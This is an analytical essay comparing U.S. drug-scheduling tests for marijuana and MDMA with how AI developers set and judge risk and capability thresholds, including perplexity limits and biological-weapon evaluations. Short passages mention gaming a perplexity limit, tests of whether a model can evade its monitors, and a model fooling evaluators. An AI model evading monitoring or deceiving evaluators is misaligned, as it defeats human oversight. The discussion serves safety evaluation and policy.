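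Other industries already have such limits. Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider an annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Stating the limit directly exposes the value judgment. A company that commits to a number in advance has less room to decide, once it has a finished model to sell, that the risk is acceptable after all. It can also change its safeguards as better ones appear, as long as the risk stays under the limit. But nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Aircraft engineers can work from failure records and millions of flight-hours, while there is no such record of biological attacks planned with AI. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce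 low estimates.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. The regulator or company first chooses an acceptable level of harm. Analysts then trace the steps by which a model could contribute to that harm, and identify the ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and testers only have to check whether a model has it. The regulator or company considers benefits when choosing the acceptable level, which avoids the problem with the Lancet committee's scale, which counts only harms. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make that choice.

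A year later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to begin developing a common standard for AI risk tiers. They produced a framework for further work rather than a finished standard.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, went further and tried to quantify the risk. They wanted a minimum threshold that outsiders could audit at every company. For each way an attacker might use a model, they multiply the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds.

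Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. The last step is to multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 if anyone can download the model, because users can then strip out its protections. If the factor for trusted customers were 0.2, the added harm would fall to $5 million, although the model's abilities would be the same.

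The chance that an attack on a company network succeeds is itself a product of the chances at each stage, because the attacker has to get through all of them. If there are five stages, about 3 percent of attacks succeed when the chance at each is 50 percent, and about 17 percent when it is 70 percent. A model that helps moderately at every stage can therefore make attacks about five times as likely to succeed. Moderate errors in analysts' estimates for every stage likewise produce a large error in their overall estimate.

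The real inputs are rough. Anterola and colleagues assume that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, based on an estimate that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. Anterola and colleagues describe their own success rates, attack volumes and release adjustments as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. This result is useful because a company that set a precise-looking limit for biological risk would be hiding how little anyone knows.

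Their comparison of company policies also suggests why a common unit would help. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on the additional harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so OpenAI can rate a model High even if it doesn't reach Google DeepMind's threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

Even with a common unit, someone would still have to choose the limit. California's law on frontier AI counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A better model of cybercrime won't close that gap, because the two documents set different standards for how bad a disaster has to be before it counts.

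### Perplexity as a speed limit

The third kind of risk Anterola and colleagues studied was AI that speeds up AI research. They gave up on estimating its harm and proposed tracking the pace of progress instead. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to measure this pace. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

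A language model predicts text piece by piece, giving a probability to each piece that might come next. Perplexity depends on how much probability the model gave to the pieces that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which is called pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

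OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. The trend could be less dramatic than it looks, because OpenAI measured it on a small dataset drawn from its own code.

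On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a policy based on the measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Labs would agree on the limits, and each lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

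Perplexity is an attractive yardstick because it is a single number, a lab can calculate it before anyone has designed a test for a particular danger, and unlike training compute, it reflects better methods as well as bigger machines. But it is only distantly related to harm. Drug regulators could similarly rank drugs by potency, which chemists can measure precisely. LSD would then be near the top, because a tenth of a milligram has a strong effect, and alcohol would be at the bottom, because drinkers take it by the gram. Yet when the Lancet committee scored drugs for harm, it gave LSD 7 points and alcohol 72.

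Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and explaining why a limit should not rest on them alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and act as assistants. A lab could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning while staying under the limit.

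OpenAI's models are the best evidence for this. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the progress came from later training. A limit might encourage more of that later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that labs would rely more on reinforcement learning, which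 has alignment problems of its own.

Labs could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. An auditor would catch that trick, but might struggle with a subtler one, or with an honest change in training methods that happens to worsen the score. They also worry that labs would keep finding better methods while the limit held, and could use them all at once when it ended. They support the proposal anyway, because it would slow development somewhat and labs could improve the rules later.

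That seems right for a temporary brake, but much less so for a risk tier. A brake only has to slow most models, while a tier has to group models that need the same safeguards. Pachocki had said that the measure was detached from practical safety tests, made it hard to compare labs, and neglected later training.

Kaplan would instead use a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitoring systems, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the figures. These measures cover more of the danger, but they again raise the question of how to combine separate scores, which the Lancet committee answered with weights. If a lab averaged the three results, a modest capability score could cancel out an alarming result on evasion. It would be safer to let a bad result on any one measure hold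 a model back, especially on evasion, since a model that can fool its monitors may also be able to fool the people taking the other measurements.

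## What counts as accepted medical use

Congress used a verbal criterion, rather than a numerical score, to separate Schedule I from the other schedules. A drug belongs in Schedule I only if it has no "currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States". Congress defined only the words "United States" in the Schedule I criteria, as a federal court pointed out in 1987. Officials and judges have therefore had to decide whose acceptance counts and what evidence it takes. They have used five tests since 1982, and marijuana has passed two and failed three.

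### MDMA and FDA approval

In the early 1980s, some American psychiatrists gave patients MDMA, now better known as ecstasy, during therapy sessions. The drug was not on any schedule. Dealers were selling it too, and in 1984 the DEA proposed putting it in Schedule I. Several psychiatrists and researchers, including Lester Grinspoon of Harvard Medical School, asked for a hearing.

FDA published a definition of accepted medical use in 1982, while reviewing THC, the main intoxicating ingredient of marijuana. A drug had an accepted medical use if companies could lawfully market it under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which for a new drug meant getting FDA's approval. FDA reasoned that a medical use could not be accepted if it was illegal whenever the drug crossed a state line. It also reasoned that without the data companies submit for approval, an agency had no basis for concluding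 that the use was acceptable by medical standards.

Francis Young, DEA's chief administrative law judge, heard the MDMA case; his role was to take evidence and recommend a decision to the agency's head. In May 1986 Young rejected the FDA definition and looked instead at what doctors were doing. He found that psychiatrists had an accepted medical use for MDMA and recommended Schedule III. John Lawn, the head of DEA, refused, kept FDA approval as the test, and put MDMA in Schedule I that autumn.

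Grinspoon sued, and the federal appeals court in Boston ruled in his favour in *Grinspoon v. DEA* in 1987. As Kreit recounts, the judges objected mainly that a drug can lack FDA approval for reasons unrelated to its medical value. A company's application may omit patent information or propose a misleading label. Or nobody may apply, because nobody can patent the drug and earn back the cost of the trials.

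The judges had two further reasons. First, Congress had recently given DEA the power to schedule drugs in an emergency, but had exempted FDA-approved drugs. The judges inferred that Congress relied on FDA approval as a shortcut in emergencies and expected something more thorough in ordinary cases. Second, the ordinary process includes a hearing, which would be pointless for an unapproved drug if the lack of FDA approval had already settled the matter.

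The court rejected one meaning of "accepted medical use" but did not choose another. It could not tell with certainty what Congress had intended, so it sent the question back to DEA. DEA wrote a new test and still returned MDMA to Schedule I in March 1988.

### The marijuana petition of 1972

The National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) petitioned in 1972 to remove marijuana from Schedule I. The case lasted 22 years and produced four appeals court opinions. Much of the early dispute was over procedure, so Young did not hear the medical evidence until the late 1980s.

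Young held that a medical use is accepted if a significant minority of doctors accept it. His test resembles one in malpractice law, where a doctor can defend a treatment by showing that a respectable minority of the profession would have given it. In September 1988 Young found that marijuana met this test for nausea from chemotherapy and muscle spasms from multiple sclerosis, but not for glaucoma. He called it "one of the safest therapeutically active substances known to man" and recommended placing it in Schedule II.

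Lawn rejected this recommendation as well, in December 1989. He applied the test that DEA had written after losing the MDMA case, which had eight requirements:

1. scientific knowledge of the drug's chemistry
2. knowledge of its toxicology and pharmacology in animals
3. proof from clinical trials that it works in humans
4. general availability of the drug and of information about it
5. recognition in standard medical references, journals or textbooks
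6. specific uses for treating recognised disorders
7. recognition by organisations of physicians
8. recognition and use by a substantial segment of American doctors

In 1991 the federal appeals court in Washington found that a Schedule I drug apparently could not meet three of the criteria in DEA's test for accepted medical use: general availability, recognition in standard references, and use by a substantial segment of doctors. Because Schedule I exists partly to stop doctors from getting a drug easily, the judges were "hard-pressed to understand" how anyone could show that such a drug was generally available. They found the test mostly acceptable but asked DEA to reconsider.

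DEA published the five-part test on March 26, 1992. A drug that FDA had approved automatically had an accepted medical use. Any other drug had to meet all five requirements:

1. Its chemistry must be known and reproducible, so that manufacturers can make standard doses.
2. Researchers must have tested its safety well enough.
3. Sound, well-controlled trials must show that it works against a specific, recognised disorder.
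4. Qualified experts must accept it. DEA required a national consensus and said that a material conflict of opinion ruled one out.
5. The scientific evidence must be widely available, in enough detail for experts to judge the drug's safety and effectiveness themselves.

Young had let a significant minority of doctors establish a medical use. DEA now required consensus, so a significant minority could block a use that most doctors accepted.

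DEA read the Boston court's ruling narrowly. In its view, the ruling barred it from requiring FDA approval but did not bar it from requiring the scientific standards behind approval. DEA also relied on the original schedules of 1970. Congress had included some drugs in Schedules II to V that FDA never approved, but these were either generally recognised as safe and effective or old enough to be exempt from approval. DEA concluded that Congress had equated accepted medical use with the core standards of the food and drug law. That is a reasonable account of the medicines Congress considered at the time, but it is weaker evidence of how Congress wanted DEA to treat a drug that doctors adopted later without FDA's involvement.

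The federal appeals court in Washington upheld DEA's five-part test in 1994, and the test stood for three decades. But courts at that time accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law it administered as long as the reading was reasonable, so the judges decided only that DEA's reading was permissible. Since the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, a court would have to decide whether DEA's reading is the best one.

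Marks's complaint that law enforcement took over medical judgments fits this history fairly well, since DEA decided what medical acceptance meant and HHS went along with it until 2023. However, DEA took most of its definition from FDA's rules, and the doctors it overruled were the ones treating patients.

### The two-part test of 2023

In October 2022 President Biden asked HHS and the Attorney General to review marijuana's schedule. HHS recommended Schedule III in August 2023, using a new test for accepted medical use. HHS left DEA's five-part test in place but called the new one "independently sufficient", so a drug that passed it could have an accepted medical use even if it failed DEA's.

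Part 1 requires widespread medical use of the drug, under the supervision of licensed practitioners, in programmes that states have authorised. HHS considers three things, none of which is decisive:

- whether a substantial number of practitioners have clinical experience with at least one medical use
- whether a substantial number of the bodies that regulate medicine recognise at least one medical use
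- whether this experience is long and extensive enough to help evaluate the drug's uses and safety

Part 2 requires some credible scientific support for at least one of the conditions that passed Part 1. This support can come from favourable studies in peer-reviewed journals, even if they fall short of what the FDA requires to approve a medicine, or from a favourable assessment by an expert body such as a medical society. Unfavourable studies, expert recommendations against using the drug, and unacceptably high safety risks all count against it.

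For Part 1, HHS found that more than 30,000 practitioners had authority to recommend marijuana to more than six million patients. At the time, 38 states allowed medical use, and doctors in these programmes could recommend it for at least 15 conditions.

DEA's *Government's Post-Hearing Brief* (2026) describes how this supervision works in New Hampshire's programme. A doctor attests that the patient has a qualifying condition and symptom, and should advise on risks, type of product and dose. The patient applies to the state for a card and buys marijuana from one of four dispensaries, whose staff may not give medical advice. Certified laboratories test the products, and labels can show how much THC they contain. The patient then raises the dose gradually until the pain eases. This is looser than an ordinary prescription, which specifies the drug and the dose, but a doctor is involved.

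FDA carried out Part 2. It chose seven conditions that it expected to have the best evidence and found enough support for three of them.

Pain had the most research. FDA considered 39 randomised trials and eight observational studies, most of which it excluded for bias. The overall benefit was small. Results were better for neuropathic pain, which comes from damaged nerves, and at least one study of moderate quality found a benefit for it. Outside reviewers differed in emphasis. The National Academies of Sciences found "substantial evidence" of a benefit for pain in 2017, while University of Florida researchers whom FDA relied on called the results inconclusive or mixed.

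Two randomised trials found that cannabis extracts or the whole plant worked better than a placebo for nausea from chemotherapy. For loss of appetite caused by illness, people with HIV consumed more calories when they smoked marijuana, though the evidence that they gained weight was of low quality. FDA made no overall finding on anxiety, epilepsy, inflammatory bowel disease or post-traumatic stress, where the data were largely inconclusive, and did not need to because one condition is enough to pass.

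FDA also looked at patient surveys from Maryland and Minnesota, in which most people reported no side effects or mild ones, but it cautioned that the surveys might overstate good experiences. HHS said that Part 2 was not a finding of safety and effectiveness of the kind FDA makes when it approves a medicine. Under the test, the department could therefore maintain without contradiction that marijuana had an accepted medical use and that it had not been proved safe and effective enough to approve.

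### The Justice Department's opinion

HHS and DEA now had different tests, so Attorney General Merrick Garland asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which interprets the law for the executive branch, whether HHS's new test was lawful. In April 2024 OLC concluded that DEA's approach was "impermissibly narrow" because it refused to recognise a medical use for any drug that lacked FDA approval and failed the five-part test.

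OLC relied first on the word "accepted". In ordinary English, whether doctors accept a treatment depends at least partly on whether they use it and whether their regulators let them. Neither FDA approval nor the five-part test depends on those facts. OLC also noted that Congress mentions the food and drug law by name elsewhere in the Controlled Substances Act, so it could have mentioned it here if it had meant FDA's standards. Finally, Congress used the language of approval when it meant approval. In the 1980s, it exempted FDA-approved drugs from emergency scheduling and from new penalties for chemical copies of controlled drugs.

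Kreit found further support in the drafting of the Act. The bill the Senate passed in January 1970 would have required a "well documented and approved medical use" for Schedule III. The House version replaced "well documented and approved" with "currently accepted". The House seems to have chosen the weaker standard, and neither courts nor scholars seem to have noticed this before Kreit. But no surviving record explains the change, and somebody may just have wanted the same wording in every schedule.

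DEA objected mainly that HHS's test gave state decisions too much weight. It told OLC that states' procedures for passing laws are "generally less rigorous" than those federal agencies must follow. The objection has some force, because California's voters, not a medical body, passed the first modern medical marijuana law by ballot initiative in 1996. But states license and discipline American doctors, so a state's permission normally makes a treatment part of lawful practice.

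OLC held that meeting the two-part test was enough to establish an accepted medical use, but it left DEA free to disagree with HHS about whether a particular drug had one. In May 2024, Garland adopted HHS's conclusion and proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III. DEA normally issues such proposals, but Garland signed this one himself, and DEA said it had not yet decided.

### Marijuana under both tests

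The table applies each test to marijuana as the evidence stood in HHS's 2023 review.

| Test | Requirement | Marijuana |
|---|---|---|
| Five-part (1992) | Known and reproducible chemistry | Fails: the plant contains more than 550 known compounds, in amounts that vary with strain, growing conditions and processing |
| | Adequate safety studies | Fails: patient surveys are reassuring but are not controlled studies |
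| | Adequate and well-controlled studies of efficacy | Fails: randomised trials exist, but not of the standard FDA approval requires |
| | Acceptance by qualified experts | Fails: experts disagree, which is enough to prevent a consensus |
| | Widely available evidence | Fails: researchers have published a great deal, but not enough to establish safety and effectiveness |
| Two-part (2023) | Practitioners with clinical experience | Passes: more than 30,000 authorised practitioners |
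| | Recognition by regulators | Passes: 38 states |
| | Long and extensive experience | Passes: more than six million patients |
| | Credible scientific support | Passes for pain, nausea and loss of appetite |

Better trials would fix three of the failures (safety, efficacy and available evidence) and might eventually persuade the experts. But no trial could meet the chemistry requirement, because the Act defines marijuana as the plant, and plants vary. One strain, grown and processed under tight control, might give a standard dose, but DEA would still be assessing the whole species. Anyone petitioning to reschedule marijuana under the five-part test was therefore bound to lose, whatever the research found.

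Marijuana's prospects improved only because both the evidence and the test changed. The table below applies each test to the evidence from each period.

| | Evidence in 1992 | Evidence in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-part test | Fails | Fails |
| Two-part test | Almost certainly fails | Passes |

In 1992 no state had a medical marijuana programme on anything like the present scale, so marijuana would have failed Part 1. Such programmes existed by 2023, but the old test gave them no weight.

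The change of test matters more when the comparison covers a shorter period. DEA last refused to reschedule marijuana in August 2016, when it found, with HHS's agreement, that the drug failed all five parts of its test. More than 20 states already had medical programmes by then. The National Academies' favourable review of pain research came out five months later, but most of the studies it covered predated DEA's refusal. HHS might well have reached its 2023 answer in 2016 if it had used its 2023 test.

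### The evidence at the 2026 hearing

DEA held a hearing on Garland's proposal from June 29 to July 15, 2026, before Judge Julius. In April the Justice Department (2026) had moved state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III by a separate order, but the hearing concerned marijuana as a whole. DEA now argued for Schedule III and defended the HHS test it had doubted two years before. All the outside participants opposed the change.

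The opponents' best evidence came from the government's witnesses. According to The Drug Report, the FDA official who oversaw the marijuana review acknowledged that the agency had set the five-part test aside for a looser one, and a DEA pharmacologist said that marijuana meets none of the scientific criteria the agency uses to judge medical use. Hasse (2026), in *Marijuana Can No Longer Remain in Schedule I*, counted 25 citations of this pharmacologist in the opponents' closing brief and one in the government's. The government's brief cites her for the point that marijuana has no consistent, reproducible chemical profile, which the government conceded because it does not matter under the two-part test.

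Opponents argue from these facts that HHS designed the test so that marijuana would pass. A president asked for a review of this one drug, which would have failed the existing standard. Within a year HHS had produced a new standard that counted state programmes, which marijuana had and other Schedule I drugs mostly lacked. Oregon, for example, licenses sessions with psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, but the trained facilitators who run them need not be doctors, so the sessions would do little to satisfy Part 1.

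The timing is suspicious, and HHS would have a better answer if it had published the test before starting its marijuana review. The FDA official testified that the agency has since used the two-part test in other rescheduling matters, which counts against the idea that it was made only for marijuana. That evidence would be stronger if another drug had clearly passed or failed. But a test written with a result in mind can still be the right reading of the law, and the old test is open to the same suspicion, since DEA wrote it after losing in court twice and used it to keep marijuana in Schedule I.

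Supporters of rescheduling have a strongest argument in how closely the old test resembled drug approval. In 1987 the Boston court told DEA that accepted use and FDA approval were different, and DEA responded with a test that required nearly everything approval does. Under that test, tens of thousands of practitioners could treat millions of people for years without the government having to consider whether this amounted to medical acceptance. DEA also cited survey evidence that people still ask a practitioner's advice in states where they could buy marijuana without it, a sign that they are genuinely interested in treatment.

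Even if all 30,000 practitioners were doctors, though, they would make up only about 3 percent of the roughly one million doctors in the United States. Practitioners who are authorized to recommend a drug also don't necessarily believe in it. This group could fairly be called Young's significant minority, but not DEA's national consensus.

The two sides disagreed less about whether marijuana works than their briefs suggest. DEA called Corey Burchman, a pain specialist from New Hampshire, who testified that marijuana had helped his patients and allowed some of them to stop taking opioids. Such experience cannot separate the drug's effect from a placebo effect or from improvement that would have happened anyway. But by DEA's account, two experts on the other side also made concessions. Bertha Madras, an addiction researcher, said there was scientific evidence, though weak, that marijuana helps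 with neuropathic pain. Kenneth Finn, another pain specialist, had once recommended marijuana to patients and still thought it likely to have some therapeutic benefit. His main concerns were dosing and quality control.

Those worries are behind the chemistry requirement, and they are serious. A doctor who recommends marijuana cannot know what the patient will take as precisely as one who prescribes a tablet from a pharmacy. In its own brief, the government notes that no unified controls cover how growers and manufacturers in the state programmes make their products. This is a reason for stricter manufacturing rules, but it does not show that doctors have no accepted use for the drug.

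The GAO report in September gave the opponents a new argument. FDA officials had told the auditors that the two-part test "has not replaced other methods" and was "an additional framework", and that FDA approval remained the most straightforward way to show an accepted medical use. The Drug Report presented this as an admission that the test was never the standard. But HHS had said much the same in 2023, when it introduced the test as one sufficient route among several, so the officials' statements do little to weaken the government's case.

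A drug can now show an accepted medical use by getting FDA approval, passing the five-part test or passing the two-part test. It needs only one of the three, so whichever is easiest for a given drug decides the matter. Keeping the five-part test doesn't make the standard stricter, because a drug that passes the two-part test doesn't need to pass it as well.

Judge Julius may have little room to choose between the tests. DEA maintains that OLC's opinion binds it, and Julius, who sits within DEA, asked both sides to address that question in their briefs. Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard* reports that a DEA lawyer also told Julius that opponents could not use the hearing to challenge HHS's choice of standard. If DEA is right on both points, the opponents can contest the facts at the hearing but must take their main objection to a court, which OLC's opinion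 would not bind.

Julius declined in October to reopen the hearing for more testimony about the GAO report, though he allowed further briefs (Angell, 2026, *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*). Both sides had filed their final briefs by November 6 (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). The judge's decision was still pending then, and the headlines Angell collected on November 27 included no ruling (Angell, 2026, *Court blocks DEA medical cannabis restrictions*). His ruling will be a recommendation, as Young's rulings were.

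### Trials of a Schedule I drug

The five-part test required controlled trials, which Schedule I made harder to run. Researchers need federal approval for their studies, and DEA sets a yearly quota on production of the drug for research (Congressional Research Service, 2025). American marijuana researchers also had only one lawful source, the University of Mississippi, from 1968 until 2021, so they often had to test a product quite unlike what patients were buying.

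The Washington court recognised this circularity in 1991, when it saw that DEA could not keep a drug away from doctors and then count the lack of general use against it. DEA dropped the requirements for general use but kept the demand for trials, which the court accepted in 1994. The demand for trials is less obviously circular, because research on a Schedule I drug is difficult, while general use is illegal.

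Funding was an obstacle as well as the schedule. A single randomised trial can take several years and a great deal of money. A company will usually pay for one only if it can sell a patented product afterwards, and nobody can patent an ordinary marijuana plant. University grants seldom cover trials on this scale. Much of this would have been true even if marijuana had never been scheduled, and researchers still ran dozens of smaller trials. Supporters of MDMA therapy even completed the large trials that the FDA requires, although it took them until the 2020s. In August 2024 the FDA declined to approve the treatment and asked for another trial.

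Marijuana was able to escape the circle because states let doctors recommend it while federal law still prohibited it. From 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct the state programmes. HHS later counted the clinical experience of patients in those programmes under Part 1, although the patients had been breaking federal law. A drug without such state support still has to go through FDA, and approval may lead to rescheduling of only the approved product. In 1986, after FDA approved capsules of synthetic THC dissolved in sesame oil, DEA moved the capsules to Schedule II but left THC in Schedule I.

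## What counts as crossing an AI threshold

DEA and HHS could look at the same evidence about marijuana and disagree because they required different amounts of it. AI companies face a similar problem because a capability threshold often doesn't specify how sure a company must be that a model has the capability. Companies have required different levels of certainty for different thresholds, sometimes when rating the same model.

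### From a threat scenario to a decision

An assessment starts with a threat scenario that describes who might do harm, what they would attempt, and what stops them today. Anthropic's first chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known weapon. OpenAI's High threshold concerns much the same people. OpenAI's working assumption in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is that one of the main obstacles for these people is laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge that scientists pick up in the lab and rarely write down.

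Companies test for this scenario with proxies, which measure a safer skill that the dangerous task would also require. A direct test would mean giving amateurs a model and waiting to see whether they produced a weapon. For one OpenAI test, scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, put mistakes into them, and described the failed results. The model has to find the mistakes. OpenAI also gave the questions to 12 scientists with PhDs and set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4 percent. Astra scored 48 percent.

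Proxy tests are quick, but they don't show what a person could do with the model's answers. Human-uplift trials test this more directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. In Anthropic's 2026 chemistry trial, seven chemists worked with its model and three had only the internet. The group with the model did better, but the comparison group was so small that one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result a lot.

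Companies also hire specialists to try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful that help is, a practice called red teaming. The specialists often use a "helpful-only" version, trained to refuse much less, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

At Anthropic, specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. There is no formula for combining the results.

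### Three standards of proof

Whether Astra crossed the threshold on another of OpenAI's biology tests depends on the standard of proof. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the tacit knowledge someone would need to create a biological threat. OpenAI set the threshold at 80 percent, the score a panel of experts gets when their most common answer to each question counts as the panel's answer. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63 percent, but it declined to answer many others. If every refusal counts as correct, its score rises to 54 questions, or 90 percent, so its real ability could be above or below the threshold.

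| Standard of proof | What the company needs to know | Verdict on Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be dangerous | Good evidence that the model has the ability | Not crossed: 63 percent is below the line |
| Not shown to be safe ("cannot rule out") | Good evidence that the model lacks the ability | Treated as crossed: the true score could be as high as 90 percent |
| Estimated risk above a limit | How likely the harm is, and how much is too much | Depends on the estimate and the limit |

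Applying the third standard requires more than a test score. Suppose analysts think there is a one-in-five chance that a model with these results would help amateurs, and that such help would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. The expected increase is 0.2 percentage points, which is over a limit of 0.1 but under a limit of 0.5. These numbers are invented, and a company would largely have to guess its own numbers for biological weapons.

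OpenAI uses the second standard here. It counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound on capability and, as a precaution, treats Astra as High in biology. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, although OpenAI thinks two of them may have become too easy to be informative.

The first standard, proof of danger, is hard to meet in biology even if a model is dangerous. Researchers aren't allowed to run the decisive experiment, so a sceptic can always point to a step that nobody has tested. The second standard, proof of safety, is too easy to fail. A model can do well enough on simple tests that nobody can show it is safe, long before anyone can show it is dangerous, and after that every new model needs the safeguards by default. Cybersecurity is different because testers can let a model attack a copy of a real program in a laboratory and see whether it gets in.

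### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy then required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below this threshold not to need those safeguards.

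*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards but could no longer rule it out, so it turned them on while it kept testing. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside it, had improved less, and Anthropic released it under the older ASL-2 standard.

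Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 before it had the evaluation results. After Sonnet 3.7, it expected a later model to come near the threshold soon, and it wanted the safeguards working before they were strictly necessary. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It also had to show that the model did not need the next level up, ASL-4, and concluded that it didn't.

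A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached a level from one treated as if it had. The safeguards were the same in practice, but treating Opus 4 as if it had reached the level left Anthropic the option of returning it to ASL-2 if further testing showed that it was below the threshold.

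By February 2026 Anthropic was less hopeful that testing would settle such questions, and wrote that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

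This ambiguity was a bigger problem outside Anthropic than inside it. The company could put safeguards on its own models without being sure they were necessary. But it had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for doing so. This was one of its reasons for restructuring the policy.

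Other developers had reached the same point. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

### Mythos 5 and the two weapons thresholds

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model to everyone as Claude Fable 5 and, with fewer restrictions, to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both versions and rates the underlying model on two thresholds.

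CB-1 succeeds the threshold that was in doubt for Opus 4. CB-2 covers *novel* weapons. A model crosses it if, from designing a weapon through deploying it, a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic ran five sets of automated tests and set a mark for each, above which it would consider the result notable.

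| Test | Threshold | Mark | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology questions, many with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that evades the screening of orders | CB-1 | Success for all 10 pathogens | 2 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of human participants | Above the mark |
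| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Above the mark |

The CB-1 results are mixed. On the first planning task, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earned marks, and did not think the model had become less capable. That explanation is sensible, but it also means that the 0.80 mark was not decisive.

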